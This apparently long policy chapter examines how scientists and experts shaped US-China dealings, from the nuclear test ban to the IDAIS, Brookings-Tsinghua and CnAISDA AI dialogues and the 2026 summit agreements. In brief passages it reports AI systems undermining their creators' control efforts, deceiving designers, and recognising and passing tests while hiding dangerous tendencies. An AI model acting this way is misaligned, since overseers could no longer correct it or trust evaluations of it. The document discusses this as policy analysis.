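Chinese weapons scientists do seem to have influenced when China accepted a test ban, by urging it to test faster first. In 1986 two leading bomb designers, Deng Jiaxian and Yu Min, sent the leadership a memorandum arguing that the United States and the Soviet Union had learned nearly all they could from tests and might soon agree to stop, leaving other countries behind. They advised China to speed up its own programme before that happened. Chinese accounts credit the memorandum with allowing the country to complete the tests it needed. These accounts celebrate both men as national heroes and may exaggerate, but the argument reached people with power ten years before the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty,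 and policy followed it. The advice made a test ban acceptable to China by reducing how much the ban would limit its weapons programme.

Specialists also advised the Chinese delegation in Geneva. China first wanted the treaty to permit nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes, such as excavation, but gave this up in June 1996. It held out longer over inspections. A draft that month would have let a simple majority of the 51-member executive council, or 26 votes, approve an inspection. China wanted two thirds, or 34. In August the American and Chinese governments settled on 30, a midpoint reached by bargaining rather than seismological analysis.

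It is unclear what the talks with American scientists added. Chinese designers spent eight years discussing verification with experts, which probably made the technical parts of the treaty less alarming to them. This may have influenced leaders who relied on their judgement, but no published document shows that the argument reached the Chinese leadership from the academy's meetings. China has also never ratified the treaty, which is more consistent with wanting the credit for signing than with having come to believe in the ban.

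### Four days in March 2026

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), run by an American non-profit foundation, is one of the main places where AI researchers present peer-reviewed work. In 2025 China overtook the United States in papers presented there, and Tsinghua University replaced Google as the largest contributor, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026).

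On 23 March 2026, the organisers of the AI conference NeurIPS released a handbook for that year's authors. It said the NeurIPS foundation could not provide services such as peer review and publication to people representing institutions under US sanctions. *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (Caixin Global, 2026) reported that NeurIPS had never before explicitly tied submissions to sanctions.

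The handbook also linked to a search tool on the US Treasury's website, and this link caused most of the trouble. The tool covers both the Treasury's list of "specially designated nationals", with whom Americans may do almost no business, and lists with much narrower restrictions. Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC, for example, appear on one that restricts only trade in their securities. Anyone who followed the link would have concluded that NeurIPS had banned both companies as well. Reuters pointed out that Huawei had sponsored earlier conferences.

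The CCF responded on Wednesday by urging all Chinese computer scientists not to submit papers to NeurIPS or review for it. It said it would remove the conference from its catalogue if the organisers did not promptly correct the rule (詹, 2026, *中国科协、中国计算机学会发布声明!*, *Guangming Daily*).

By Thursday the protest had spread beyond China. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* quotes Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore with no connection to any listed institution, who announced that she would not referee papers. *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* (Tang, 2026) reports that CAST issued a condemnation the same day. The Star's *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference* (2026), an AFP report, dates a similar commentary to Friday and adds that the Chinese Association of Automation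 had joined the boycott.

On Friday 27 March 2026, the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST) stopped accepting applications for money to attend NeurIPS and redirected the funds, mainly to conferences in China (*Statement*, 2026). CAST also said it would no longer count papers from that year's NeurIPS as representative achievements when scientists applied for its projects.

NeurIPS soon withdrew the rule, Baptista reported for Reuters. NeurIPS (2026) blamed a miscommunication between the foundation and its lawyers, accepted responsibility and apologised. The organisers replaced the link and narrowed the ban to designated nationals and their affiliates, which they said had been their practice in earlier years. The narrower ban still excludes some Chinese institutions, since Tang puts the number of Chinese entities on the list at about 873. The revised rule, NeurIPS's *Institutional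 Eligibility*, wrongly places the sanctions office in the State Department rather than the Treasury.

### How much the boycott achieved

CAST's statement is unlikely to have caused the reversal alone, because it came only hours earlier. The foundation had to consult its lawyers and rewrite the policy, and had probably begun by then. The CCF's call two days earlier, together with complaints from researchers in other countries, is a more likely cause. NeurIPS would presumably have corrected a genuine legal mistake eventually, but the threat of losing many of its authors and reviewers six weeks before papers were due gave it a strong reason to do so that week.

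The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers had made a similar mistake in 2019, when it barred Huawei's employees from reviewing papers. After Chinese protests, it lifted the ban once the US Commerce Department had clarified that export rules did not require it. In both cases an independent association read American law too broadly until protests led it to check. The mistake is understandable, because breaking sanctions can bring heavy penalties, while excluding a few foreign authors usually has no consequences for the organiser. Yasser Roudi of King's College London suggested to The Transmitter that NeurIPS should at least have told people whether it had asked the Treasury for an exemption.

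The Chinese bodies showed that they could mobilise a profession quickly. The CCF called for a boycott after two days, and CAST tied funding to it after four. There is no public evidence that Party officials ordered either step, and the CCF had its own grievance because the rule threatened its members' careers. An independent association in its position might well have protested too, but it could not have counted on a government-funded federation to back the protest with grants and recognition.

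CAST's measures were narrow, because CAST is not China's main source of research grants and it exempted papers that the relevant Chinese society had assessed. They worked mostly by signalling disapproval. A Chinese scientist who had held a senior reviewing post at NeurIPS told The Wire China in April that many colleagues would not submit, for fear that a paper there would look "politically incorrect" and hurt their careers. Another researcher was still undecided, partly because his co-authors in other countries and companies had different interests. Meanwhile, national bodies including CAST had approached the organisers of Chinese AI conferences about making the conferences more competitive.

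The apology did not satisfy CAST, which still held its position in mid-April and does not appear to have announced any change since. The CCF seems to have been content with the correction. *CCF推荐的国际学术会议 (软件工程 + 人工智能)*, a list of conference deadlines on a Shanghai Jiao Tong University website, still placed NeurIPS in the CCF's top rank, though the page may have been out of date.

Scientists may not always follow these bodies. In a separate decision, the CCF lowered a different AI conference, IJCAI, from rank A to rank B. 雷峰网's *IJCAI 2026 复盘局*, a Chinese technology outlet's account of the August conference, reports that Chinese authors still submitted more than 4,000 papers, over 60% of the total. It concludes that people may have overestimated the catalogue's influence. Some of those authors may have submitted before they knew of the change, and a lower rank carries no political stigma. Still,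 the CCF evidently cannot stop Chinese authors from submitting in large numbers just by lowering a conference's rank.

NeurIPS opened in Sydney on 6 December 2026, with further sites in Paris and Atlanta. *AI顶会正在悄然改变* (2026), an article in *China Science Daily* (中国科学报), predicted nearly 8,000 papers and attendance that might exceed the previous year's record of 26,400. It did not mention the boycott. These totals cannot show how many Chinese scientists stayed away, because the field is growing so fast that papers from elsewhere could have filled the gap.

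Some prominent Chinese researchers took part. A Peking University scientist helped organise the tutorials, and the programme included a talk on 8 December by Liu Tie-Yan, president of the Beijing Zhongguancun Academy, a research institute. According to 网易's *NeurIPS 2026 首度跨三洲办会！刘铁岩成国内高校院所特邀演讲第一人* (2026), he was the first scholar based at a university or institute in mainland China to be invited to speak at the main venue.

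## How Chinese and Western AI experts confer

Chinese and Western researchers present their results at conferences such as NeurIPS, but they meet elsewhere to discuss what their governments might agree on. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have led a dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) began in 2023. In 2025, eight Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which represents China in meetings with foreign AI safety institutes.

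| | IDAIS | Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue | CnAISDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who convenes it | Four scientists, with a non-profit organiser, the Safe AI Forum | Brookings and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy | Its member institutions |
| Money | Grants from American foundations | Brookings has many donors; Tsinghua is a state university | No budget of its own as of October 2025 |
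| Who attends | Senior AI scientists, governance experts, a few people from companies | Former officials and other experts | Chinese scientists and policy scholars, with foreign guests |
| Ties to government | Closer on the Chinese side than on the Western side | Former officials on both sides | State support, but no clear place in the bureaucracy |
| What it produces | Public statements | Private discussions and ideas for policy | Workshops, proposals and representation abroad |
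| Who receives it | Governments, AI developers and the public | Officials in both capitals | Foreign institutes and the Chinese government |

### IDAIS and its five statements

Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua convened the first IDAIS meeting. Bengio and Yao have won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, and Zhang is a former president of the Chinese search company Baidu. They met in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, shortly before the British government's AI summit at Bletchley Park. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) lists nineteen signatories of their statement.

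The Safe AI Forum, which runs the meetings, began as a project of the American research group FAR.AI. It became an independent non-profit in 2025, according to *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025). The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists grants for the dialogues of $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026. Longterm Wiki's *Safe AI Forum — Operating Expenses* records another $1,167,513 from Open Philanthropy for the Forum's work on AI policy. The Forum takes no money from AI companies. No donor has as much control over IDAIS as Cyrus Eaton had over the first Pugwash conferences, but these grants are all American, and a suspicious official in Beijing could hold that against the dialogues.

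The statements have changed a good deal in thirty months.

| Meeting | Main concern | Limits on AI systems | How to check them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, October 2023 | Misuse and loss of control | Immediate shutdown of any system that crosses a red line; the lines left undefined | Registration of powerful models, independent audits |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Misuse and loss of control | Five red lines | International audits of each country's rules |
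| Venice, September 2024 | Catastrophes that could come at any time | The Beijing red lines, with earlier warning thresholds | Safety cases, and research on how states could verify one another's claims |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | AI systems that deceive their makers | Red lines that are global and verifiable | An international body to coordinate standards and verification |
| London, April 2026 | Attacks by criminals and terrorists using AI | Thresholds for cyberattack capability, set in a legal compact | Each leading country tests models itself |

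IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists the five red lines. The first four are that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek undue power, substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction, or carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own. The fifth is that no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other four.

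The list is hard to apply because the signatories did not define "unduly" or "substantially". Two governments could both accept it and still disagree about whether any given model complies.

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), from the Venice meeting, proposed early-warning thresholds to make red lines usable. These are levels of capability at which a model may be close to a red line. Models below a threshold would need only limited testing. The developer of a model above it would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument strong enough to convince other scientists that the system is safe.

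The Venice signatories also asked how one state could check another's claims, and listed three kinds of method: independent auditors, software that records what a developer has done, and features built into AI chips. The difficulty is confirming one fact without revealing others. A state might want to confirm that a rival's training run was no larger than declared, but the rival will not hand over the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained system. Dong, at Tsinghua, also calls for independent checks that expose neither weights nor trade secrets, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*. The sealed seismic stations of 1962 were a similar idea, but seismologists already had working seismometers to put in them, while the Venice signatories were asking for money to invent the instruments.

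The Shanghai meeting dealt with misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue aims their makers did not intend. The signatories wrote that some systems had already shown the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' efforts to control them. This behavior comes close to the deception that the Beijing statement had sought to prohibit sixteen months earlier, but it had no consequences because no government had adopted the limits in that statement.

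In April 2026 the scientists met at the Royal Society, Britain's national academy, but the Safe AI Forum and an Oxford University programme on AI governance organised the meeting, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) contains the declaration's full text. The signatories predicted that people with very few resources would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, with biological misuse "not far behind". They wanted developers to give trusted defenders early access to new models, so that the defenders could fix weaknesses before attackers found them, and they wanted mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders.

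The London statement contains no red lines and no method for one state to check another. This was probably deliberate. The Beijing lines would have restricted each country's own companies, so each government would have worried about cheating by the other. The London priorities need much less trust because neither government wants criminals to shut down its hospitals, and each gains from stopping them whatever the other does. But they also do less about the group's original concern, that a leading company might lose control of its own system.

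#### Who has listened

The organisers report that the scientists presented their statements to senior Chinese officials after the Beijing and Shanghai meetings, and that officials in Beijing "expressed enthusiasm". In Venice, the scientists met policymakers, including Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland. In their summaries of the first four meetings, the organisers mention no comparable session with senior American officials.

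*Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) quotes Zhang Ya-Qin as saying that many governments, including China's, had used IDAIS statements in making policy. He was praising a project he had helped to found, in its own press release, and he didn't name any policy. CnAISDA's documents provide better evidence.

### The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue

The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue is closer to diplomacy. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), two American participants, Ryan Hass and R. David Edelman, discuss the dialogue's first seven years. Both worked on relations with China as officials under President Obama. The Chinese partner is Fu Ying's centre at Tsinghua, and Fu is a former vice minister of foreign affairs. Shortly before their discussion, Edelman appeared on a United Nations stage with his Chinese counterpart, Xiao Qian.

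Edelman said the dialogue rests on mutual interest, because the two governments do not trust each other. He thought its main use was to explore where their policies might overlap while leaving both governments "total deniability". He added that officials have no time for hundred-hour discussions or fifty-page studies and depend on outsiders for them. Pugwash had offered governments the same service with the sealed seismic stations.

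Hass described progress as jagged, with some rounds that seemed to achieve nothing and others that moved quickly. Both men thought the most promising subjects were cyberattacks and biological weapons in the hands of non-state actors. The IDAIS scientists had chosen the same two subjects in London ten weeks earlier. One group may have influenced the other, but new models with alarming hacking skills would have drawn both groups' attention anyway.

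Hass and Edelman were explaining why their own work matters, and Hass acknowledged meeting scepticism about such talks inside and outside government. Neither named a policy that the dialogue had changed. By the five-question test, their account establishes that the experts met and suggests that they came to understand each other better, but it doesn't show whether anyone with power acted on what they learned.

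Even supporters of unofficial talks think the talks need approval from China's leadership. *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily on a Brookings event that October, quotes the Brookings scholar Kyle Chan on the value of a "green light from the top in China". Chinese experts can discuss a subject with less risk to themselves once the leadership has approved it.

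### CnAISDA, a network that represents a country

After the Bletchley summit, Britain and the United States set up government institutes to study the risks of advanced AI, and other countries followed. Ten members attended the first meeting of their international network in San Francisco in November 2024. China had no such institute at the time, and DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) reports that it was not among the ten, though individual Chinese experts joined some of the sessions.

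Several Chinese groups wanted to serve as the country's AI safety institute. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes new organisations appearing in Beijing and Shanghai, and websites that claimed to represent a Chinese institute. In September 2024, Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, showed a slide at the United Nations with a name almost identical to the one that the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) later took.

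CnAISDA had a website by 6 February 2025 and held its launch event on 11 February, during the AI summit in Paris. Some people mistake its July 2025 session at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, its first large appearance in China, for the launch. *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026), by the Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University, one of CnAISDA's organisers, gives the founding as February 2025, in Paris.

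The eight members are:

- Tsinghua University and Peking University
- the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences
- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which do AI research
- the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology and the China Center for Information Industry Development, which have close ties to the industry ministry

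Tsinghua is the centre of the network, which uses the university's address and telephone number. Yao and the policy scholar Xue Lan, who advises China's cabinet, spoke at the Paris launch. The website does not list Fu Ying, but she announced the association to foreign readers in a Hong Kong newspaper. CnAISDA named ten experts at the start, but no director.

CnAISDA is thus a network of existing institutions that also represents China abroad. *“China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), an account of the launch by Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, describes it as representing "the Chinese side" in dealings with foreign institutes, with the government's support. This arrangement meant the government could be represented abroad without creating a new agency or choosing among rival institutions at home. CnAISDA's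 exact relationship to the state is still unclear, although AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that an official of China's powerful planning commission has confirmed its standing. Its English name puts "safety" before "development", the reverse of the order in Chinese.

#### Compared with Western institutes

The British institute tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. It has an annual budget of £50 million and more than 100 staff, according to Singer and colleagues. The American institute, which the Trump administration renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, also tests models. CnAISDA had no staff, research teams or budget of its own in 2025, so it could only pass a foreign institute's request for a joint test to one of its members.

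Some members do test models, and by July 2026 CnAISDA was giving their work more attention. At a closed workshop in Shanghai, Yao presented Tsinghua's latest safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) to more than 70 people, including delegates from Britain and the United States. According to the Chinese security news site Secrss (2025), another member led the release of voluntary safety commitments for Chinese companies at the 2025 session. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* describes that session as the Shanghai conference's first plenary on AI safety.

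The structure helps foreigners who want to know what Beijing would accept, because Fu or Xue can at least guess what the Chinese leadership would tolerate. A British official who tests models, by contrast, can speak about the models but not about British foreign policy. The disadvantage is that American law treats some members as a threat. The United States put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on its Entity List, which restricts exports to it and makes American institutions wary of working with it.

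#### Borrowed words

Some of the language in the proposals CnAISDA distributed in Paris came from IDAIS. In Beijing in 2024, IDAIS scientists had asked that governments have "levers to stem distribution and operation of dangerous models". The Chinese text from Paris repeats this request, matching the earlier English almost word for word. The Venice statement had called for scientific consensus "on risks and red lines" and for early-warning thresholds. The Paris proposals, distributed five months later, include both requests together.

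Two groups would be unlikely to arrive at all this by chance. The obvious explanation is that Yao and Xue signed both IDAIS statements and then helped to found CnAISDA. So an unofficial international meeting shaped the text of a state-backed Chinese body, and its influence is easier to trace than that of Pugwash on the 1963 test ban.

The Paris proposals kept more of the scientists' vocabulary than of the obligations attached to it. They omit mandatory registration of models, independent audits and safety cases, all of which IDAIS had wanted. They also make the United Nations the central place for consultation, as Chinese diplomats prefer.

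### Two scientific assessments

IDAIS statements are only a few pages long and recommend actions to governments. Two larger projects review the evidence and leave the decisions to governments.

The International AI Safety Report began at the Bletchley summit. Bengio chairs it, a British government secretariat supports it, and about 100 experts contribute. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominate members of an advisory panel, but the writers control the content. For the first edition, in January 2025, Zeng Yi sat on the panel, Zhang Ya-Qin was a senior adviser, and one of the writers came from Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation.

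The second edition of the International AI Safety Report came out in February 2026. Yoshua Bengio's team had published two shorter updates in the autumn of 2025 because the technology was changing too fast for a yearly report. China was among the countries that backed the new edition, but the United States, which had supported the first, did not.

The United Nations General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and limited it to non-military uses. The secretary-general proposed 40 members from more than 2,600 applicants, and no more than two could share a nationality. Members serve as individuals for three years. The two Americans are the computer scientists Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer. The two Chinese members are Song Haitao of Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Wang Jian, who founded Alibaba's cloud computing business.

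The UN General Assembly appointed the panel's forty members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and objected to how its members were chosen. The panel's first summary report was due at a UN meeting in Geneva that July, so the members, most of whom had never worked together, had about five months to prepare it. The panel's reports are supposed to be relevant to policy without prescribing it.

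Governments do not approve the conclusions of the Safety Report or the UN panel line by line, as they do with the IPCC's. That saves time, but it also means no government has committed itself to the findings. Of the three standards for assessments described earlier, the Safety Report has the advantage in salience, because it concentrates on the most advanced systems and appears before the summits where ministers discuss them. The UN panel should look more legitimate to the many countries that don't build such systems. But only four of its 40 members come from the two countries that lead the field, and one of those two governments voted against the panel.

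The assessments and dialogues also share people. Bengio founded IDAIS with three others, chairs the Safety Report and sits on the UN panel. On the Chinese side, Yao, Xue and Fu each take part in at least two of these channels. A government that hears the same warning through all the channels has less independent confirmation than it may think, but the overlap helps ideas spread quickly, as happened with the Paris proposals.

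### How far the Pugwash comparison holds

The Beijing statement recalled that scientists and governments helped avert nuclear catastrophe during the Cold War. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* more directly compares IDAIS to Pugwash, calling it a similarly urgent exchange across a divide. The magazine's publisher, the Berggruen Institute, was a partner in the Venice meeting, so it had a reason to choose a flattering comparison.

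Much of the comparison is fair. Both groups held more than one private meeting of scientists whose reputations gave them access to officials. The four founders of IDAIS were still meeting in London after two and a half years. During the Cold War, such familiarity eventually let Paul Doty and Mikhail Millionshchikov argue usefully about missile defence.

The Chinese participants look better placed than their Soviet predecessors in one respect. Soviet delegates described conferences differently to foreigners and to the party, whereas Yao gives both audiences much the same warning. At the government-backed Shanghai conference in 2024, he said of advanced AI that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". China's leaders were promoting AI as a source of economic growth at the time, so he was not just repeating the official line.

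#### Companies hold the knowledge

The scientists at Pugwash included people who had designed nuclear weapons or advised the governments that owned them. Most of the leading figures in IDAIS, by contrast, are professors, who work outside the companies that own the most advanced AI models. As Edelman pointed out, no state has a monopoly on AI, which is largely a private invention.

Some people from AI companies have taken part. The chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance signed the Beijing statement, and a researcher from the American company Anthropic signed the Venice statement. Their signatures did not bind their employers. A broader group, including people from Huawei, Ant Group and Microsoft, contributed to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026). Singapore can invite all of them because it is on good terms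 with both China and the United States. But AI companies face no binding deadline like the one that brought engineers to the ozone treaty's technology panel.

#### The technology changes within months

Millionshchikov rejected the argument against missile defence in 1964 and had almost four years to think about it, because the weapons under discussion in 1967 were still the same. AI has changed faster. The London signatories noted that in two years AI systems had gone from well below experts with doctorates to above them on several kinds of biological question.

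The balance between the two countries also shifts. China Daily cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese models were about 15% behind their American rivals on test scores early in 2026, 9% behind in May and 3% behind by October. A proposal that appeals to Washington because it preserves a lead, or to Beijing because it gives China time to catch up, may lose that appeal before the next meeting.

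#### Nobody agrees on how to measure danger

The seismologists of 1959 disagreed about how to convert magnitude into kilotons, but both sides accepted that these were the right quantities to use. AI researchers have no accepted unit for how dangerous a model is, and tests can mislead because some models can detect when they are being tested. The second International AI Safety Report describes this as an increasingly common problem.

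Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has a dangerous tendency, and that a test would expose it 90% of the time. If the model passes, the probability that it has the tendency falls to about 9%. Now suppose that a model with the tendency recognises four tests in five and behaves well during them. The test then exposes the tendency only 18% of the time, and a pass lowers the probability only to about 45%. Chinese and American scientists who ran this test together would learn little from a pass, even if they agreed on the result.

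Partly for this reason, some experienced negotiators reject the comparison with arms control. At the Brookings event, James Lewis, who has taken part in talks with China, was asked whether arms control was a suitable framework at this stage. "The short answer is no," he replied, citing different views of the risks and a lack of the data that negotiators would need. He suggested starting with standards and guidelines. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment was more hopeful about technical exchanges, and proposed several subjects, including how to test systems that can detect when they are being tested. If that work succeeds, it may do for AI what better seismology did for the test ban. At present, AI experts are closer to the position of the test-ban experts in 1958, when the whole design of a monitoring network depended on recordings of one underground explosion.

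### Objections to the dialogues

Some American policymakers fear that talking about safety will help China build better AI. Singer and colleagues report worries that such exchanges could accidentally improve "dual-use" capabilities, as well as proposed laws to restrict joint research. The fear is reasonable for some subjects. A method that stops a model from deceiving its makers also makes it a more dependable product, and a detailed test of whether a model can help with biological weapons partly lists what an attacker needs to know. The fear is much less reasonable for IDAIS statements, which are public and contain no such details.

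*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) suggests that some exchanges cover commercial product safety and avoid national security. That would reduce the risk of leaks but exclude much of what the Brookings-Tsinghua group exists to discuss. The paper also suggests that scientists' meetings such as IDAIS could usefully examine how AI might help with safety work, for example by automating the evaluation of new models.

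Information flows in both directions. Former American officials told Chow (*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026) that safety talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and weaknesses. They meant this as a reason to hold talks, but a Chinese security official could use it to argue against them, much as American critics argued against the weapons laboratories' exchanges in 1999.

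Another complaint is that the dialogues favour China. Singer and colleagues think that Beijing supports CnAISDA mainly because it wants a place in international discussions, and only secondarily because it fears catastrophe. On this view, Western scientists make China look responsible while its companies carry on as before. The London statement is some evidence that this complaint does not apply to the Chinese scientists themselves, because it includes a point that a group existing only to promote Chinese interests would have left out. Chinese companies are among the leading publishers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and Fu Ying had defended open models against Bengio's criticism in 2025. Yet in London Yao and Zhang signed a text saying that delays before release matter especially for open-weight models, since nobody can recall them afterwards.

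Chinese critics could argue that limits on AI would preserve an American lead, just as Beijing once said the 1963 test ban preserved the lead of the existing nuclear powers. American companies have not welcomed limits either, and in Paris in 2025 Vice President JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety."

The hardest objection to answer is that talking can replace action. In 2023 and again in March 2024, the IDAIS scientists called on AI developers to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety. In Venice they asked for funds that would grow to "a significant fraction" of the world's spending on AI research. The London statement gives no figure. The scientists may have become more realistic or grown used to being ignored. But governments seem unlikely to have imposed the one-third minimum if the scientists had stayed at home, and the meetings take only a few days a year.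 The objection is stronger against governments, which can send an official to praise a statement and then present that praise as a policy.

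## Did experts shape the AI agreements of 2024 to 2026?

The American and Chinese governments have made a few short agreements on AI since 2024. The most important are a statement that humans will control the use of nuclear weapons and a plan for a channel to report AI incidents. Experts had proposed something like the incident channel well before officials did. But nobody has shown that their proposals reached the people who adopted the plan, and both governments had their own reasons for each agreement.

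### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The first official talks on AI between the United States and China took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, explains that they achieved little because the United States sent technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while China sent foreign-policy specialists who wanted the United States to lift its export controls. The governments held no second round before President Biden left office.

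On 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this statement in their published accounts of the meeting, but they did not turn it into a treaty or set up any way to verify it.

Under President Trump, AI came up at three summits in 2026 and at one meeting of ministers.

| Date in 2026 | Place | What came of it |
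|---|---|---|
| 14–15 May | Beijing | Trump and Xi agree that officials should talk about AI |
| 20 September | New York | First AI dialogue; the United States proposes incident alerts |
| 23–25 September | Washington | A standing dialogue and an incident channel |
| 19 November | Shenzhen | According to Washington, an understanding on humans in military decisions |

The May agreement was loose. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) describes it as a decision to launch talks, while Lim and Kok write in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026) that the leaders discussed the idea without formalising it.

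In September, Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Within a week the two presidents had agreed to set up an AI safety channel. The two governments' statements were almost identical, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes both. Each has one sentence on a dialogue about risks and benefits, one on a further exchange and one on the channel. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) adds that the presidents agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, but that the summit produced no major breakthroughs.

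The US and Chinese governments use different names for the subject of their talks. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, and says the leaders agreed on the term. *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, calls them a dialogue on artificial intelligence.

#### Three accounts of one meeting

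The evidence for the Shenzhen understanding is what American officials said afterwards. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He added that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report.

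Trump was vaguer. In an interview on the day of the meeting, he said that he and Xi favoured some limits on AI, at least minimal ones, according to B.T.'s Danish report *Trump* (2026). Asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not got into definitions. The next day he said they had agreed to draw up AI safety rules together, according to the Russian state agency Sputnik.

Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting does not mention a military agreement. It reports Xi as saying that the two countries should communicate more to prevent AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. Nine days later, Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the understanding would work. Xi may well have agreed to it in conversation, but only one government has described the commitment, whereas both published the same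 sentence in 2024.

#### Did the November dialogue happen?

The September statements promised another exchange in November. On 10 November Bessent said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the governments had announced no separate date.

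By 5 December there was still no public report of a separate session. The governments most likely counted the conversation in Shenzhen as the November exchange, but this is an inference. If so, the participants were politicians. Xinhua names four senior Chinese officials who attended, including He Lifeng, and no scientists.

The written record on AI is therefore one sentence from 2024 and a few more from September 2026. EconoTimes notes that the public documents do not specify who would staff the incident channel, which incidents count, or what either government should do after an alert. Trump and Xi are due to meet for a fourth time at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they already have tariff cuts and an expiring trade truce to settle. Neither government has announced anything on AI for that meeting.

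### AI safety in the hands of trade negotiators

Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry as saying the New York dialogue took place under the two countries' economic and trade consultations, then in their eighth round. The state broadcaster China Central Television identified Bessent and He Lifeng as the lead officials for both AI and trade.

An advantage of this arrangement is that a proposal can become policy in days, because the two men meet often and report to their presidents. A specialised AI office would probably have needed months to get the same sentence into a summit statement.

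The disadvantage is that AI safety is now negotiated alongside tariffs and chips. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reports that Xi came to Washington hoping Trump would loosen American chip controls. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened them instead. Trade negotiators usually give something in one area to gain something in another, and AI safety is badly suited to that. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, argues that making AI safe takes a sustained desire to solve the problem, so a government that does the work only as a concession will do it badly. The AI talks also have no separate forum, so a dispute over tariffs could stop them, much as the bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade stopped arms control talks in 1999.

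The choice of negotiators probably influences which subjects they discuss, too. Finance officials worry about banks, and Singer reports that Bessent had warned by May that criminals could use AI to attack American banks on a large scale. Cyberattacks came first on the American agenda. Neither delegation has an obvious advocate for the IDAIS scientists' original concern that a company might lose control of its own system.

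Experts also have to find new officials who will listen to them. The former diplomats and security officials of the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue may have less useful contacts in a treasury or a commerce ministry. But neither department tests AI models, so both will need technical advice if they want the incident channel to work. In Haas's theory, this kind of uncertainty gives experts a chance to influence policy.

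### Who thought of the incident channel?

#### The proposals

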